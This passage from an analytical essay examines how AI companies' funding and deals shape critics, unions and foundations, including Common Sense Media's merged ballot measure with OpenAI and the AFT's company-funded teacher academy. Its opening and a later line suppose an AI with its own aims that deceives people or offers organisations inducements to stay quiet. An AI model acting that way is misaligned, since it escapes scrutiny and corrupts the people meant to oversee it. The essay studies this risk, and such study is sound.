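None of these questions describes an AI with aims of its own. Someone who uses a chatbot despite distrusting its maker may be worried about privacy or advertising, and might react quite differently to a system that testers had caught deceiving people. The questions also don't cover whether people would keep quiet in return for access.

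### Company money, leaders and members

Organisations that study or criticise AI have different rules about company money. The Centre for Future Generations' *Our funding* rules out primary funding from companies or governments. Partnership on AI, which technology companies helped to found, accepts corporate money only as general support that donors cannot tie to particular work, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. A donor who dislikes the work can still stop giving.

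A critic can also gain something other than money. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and OpenAI had often been at odds, and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a child-safety bill that the group co-sponsored, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Each then planned its own measure for the California ballot. CalMatters (2026) reports that OpenAI's measure largely repeated existing law, while the group's would have banned children from using some AI systems. On January 9, 2026, they merged the two measures. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the joint measure, which it called the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the country.

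In March, other critics, including the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) and child-safety and civil society groups, asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, which they said would protect the company and limit families' ability to sue. OpenAI's deal with one critic had provoked others, as the Canadian supermarket's deal with Pollution Probe had. Common Sense Media may have been co-opted, or it may have pushed OpenAI further than anyone else had. The critics disagreed about the measure's contents, so they could have quarrelled over it even if OpenAI had not been involved.

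Unions have accepted company support too. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are paying $23 million for an academy run with the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) to train teachers in AI, according to Education International. The AFT referred to the Trump administration's hostility to public education in its email announcing the academy. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, later told Education Week (2026) that the companies had kept their promises not to influence the curriculum. Despite the funding, the AFT wants secondary students to use AI only under a teacher's supervision and endorsed the March declaration, though nobody knows what it would have demanded without the academy.

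Microsoft had earlier promised to stay neutral when unions affiliated with the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, tried to organise workers, according to *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025). That promise may be worth more to the unions than cash. Microsoft could make it because it employs people the unions want as members, whereas an AI would have to offer something else.

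Some of the AFT's members objected to the academy. In an October 2025 resolution, the state council of the AFT's California affiliate, CFT (2025), put "partnerships" in quotation marks and complained that OpenAI saw its donation as a way to enlist teachers in bringing AI into classrooms. A similar dispute broke out at the Blender Foundation, which makes free software for 3D artists, after it accepted Anthropic as a corporate member of its development fund. Siddi (2026) apologised in *Upcoming Blender Development Fund and AI Policies* for not consulting contributors first. The foundation kept the money as a single donation rather than as a membership that Anthropic could cancel.

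In both cases the leaders accepted an offer before finding out how many of their members minded, much as party leaders in Africa risked losing their activists by joining a government. The protests don't reveal what most members thought, because satisfied members seldom pass resolutions. National surveys can't show this either, because they measure individuals' views of AI in general, while organisations decide on particular offers. A union whose teachers are worried about AI may still accept the training, and a hospital board may turn down a service that most of its doctors want.
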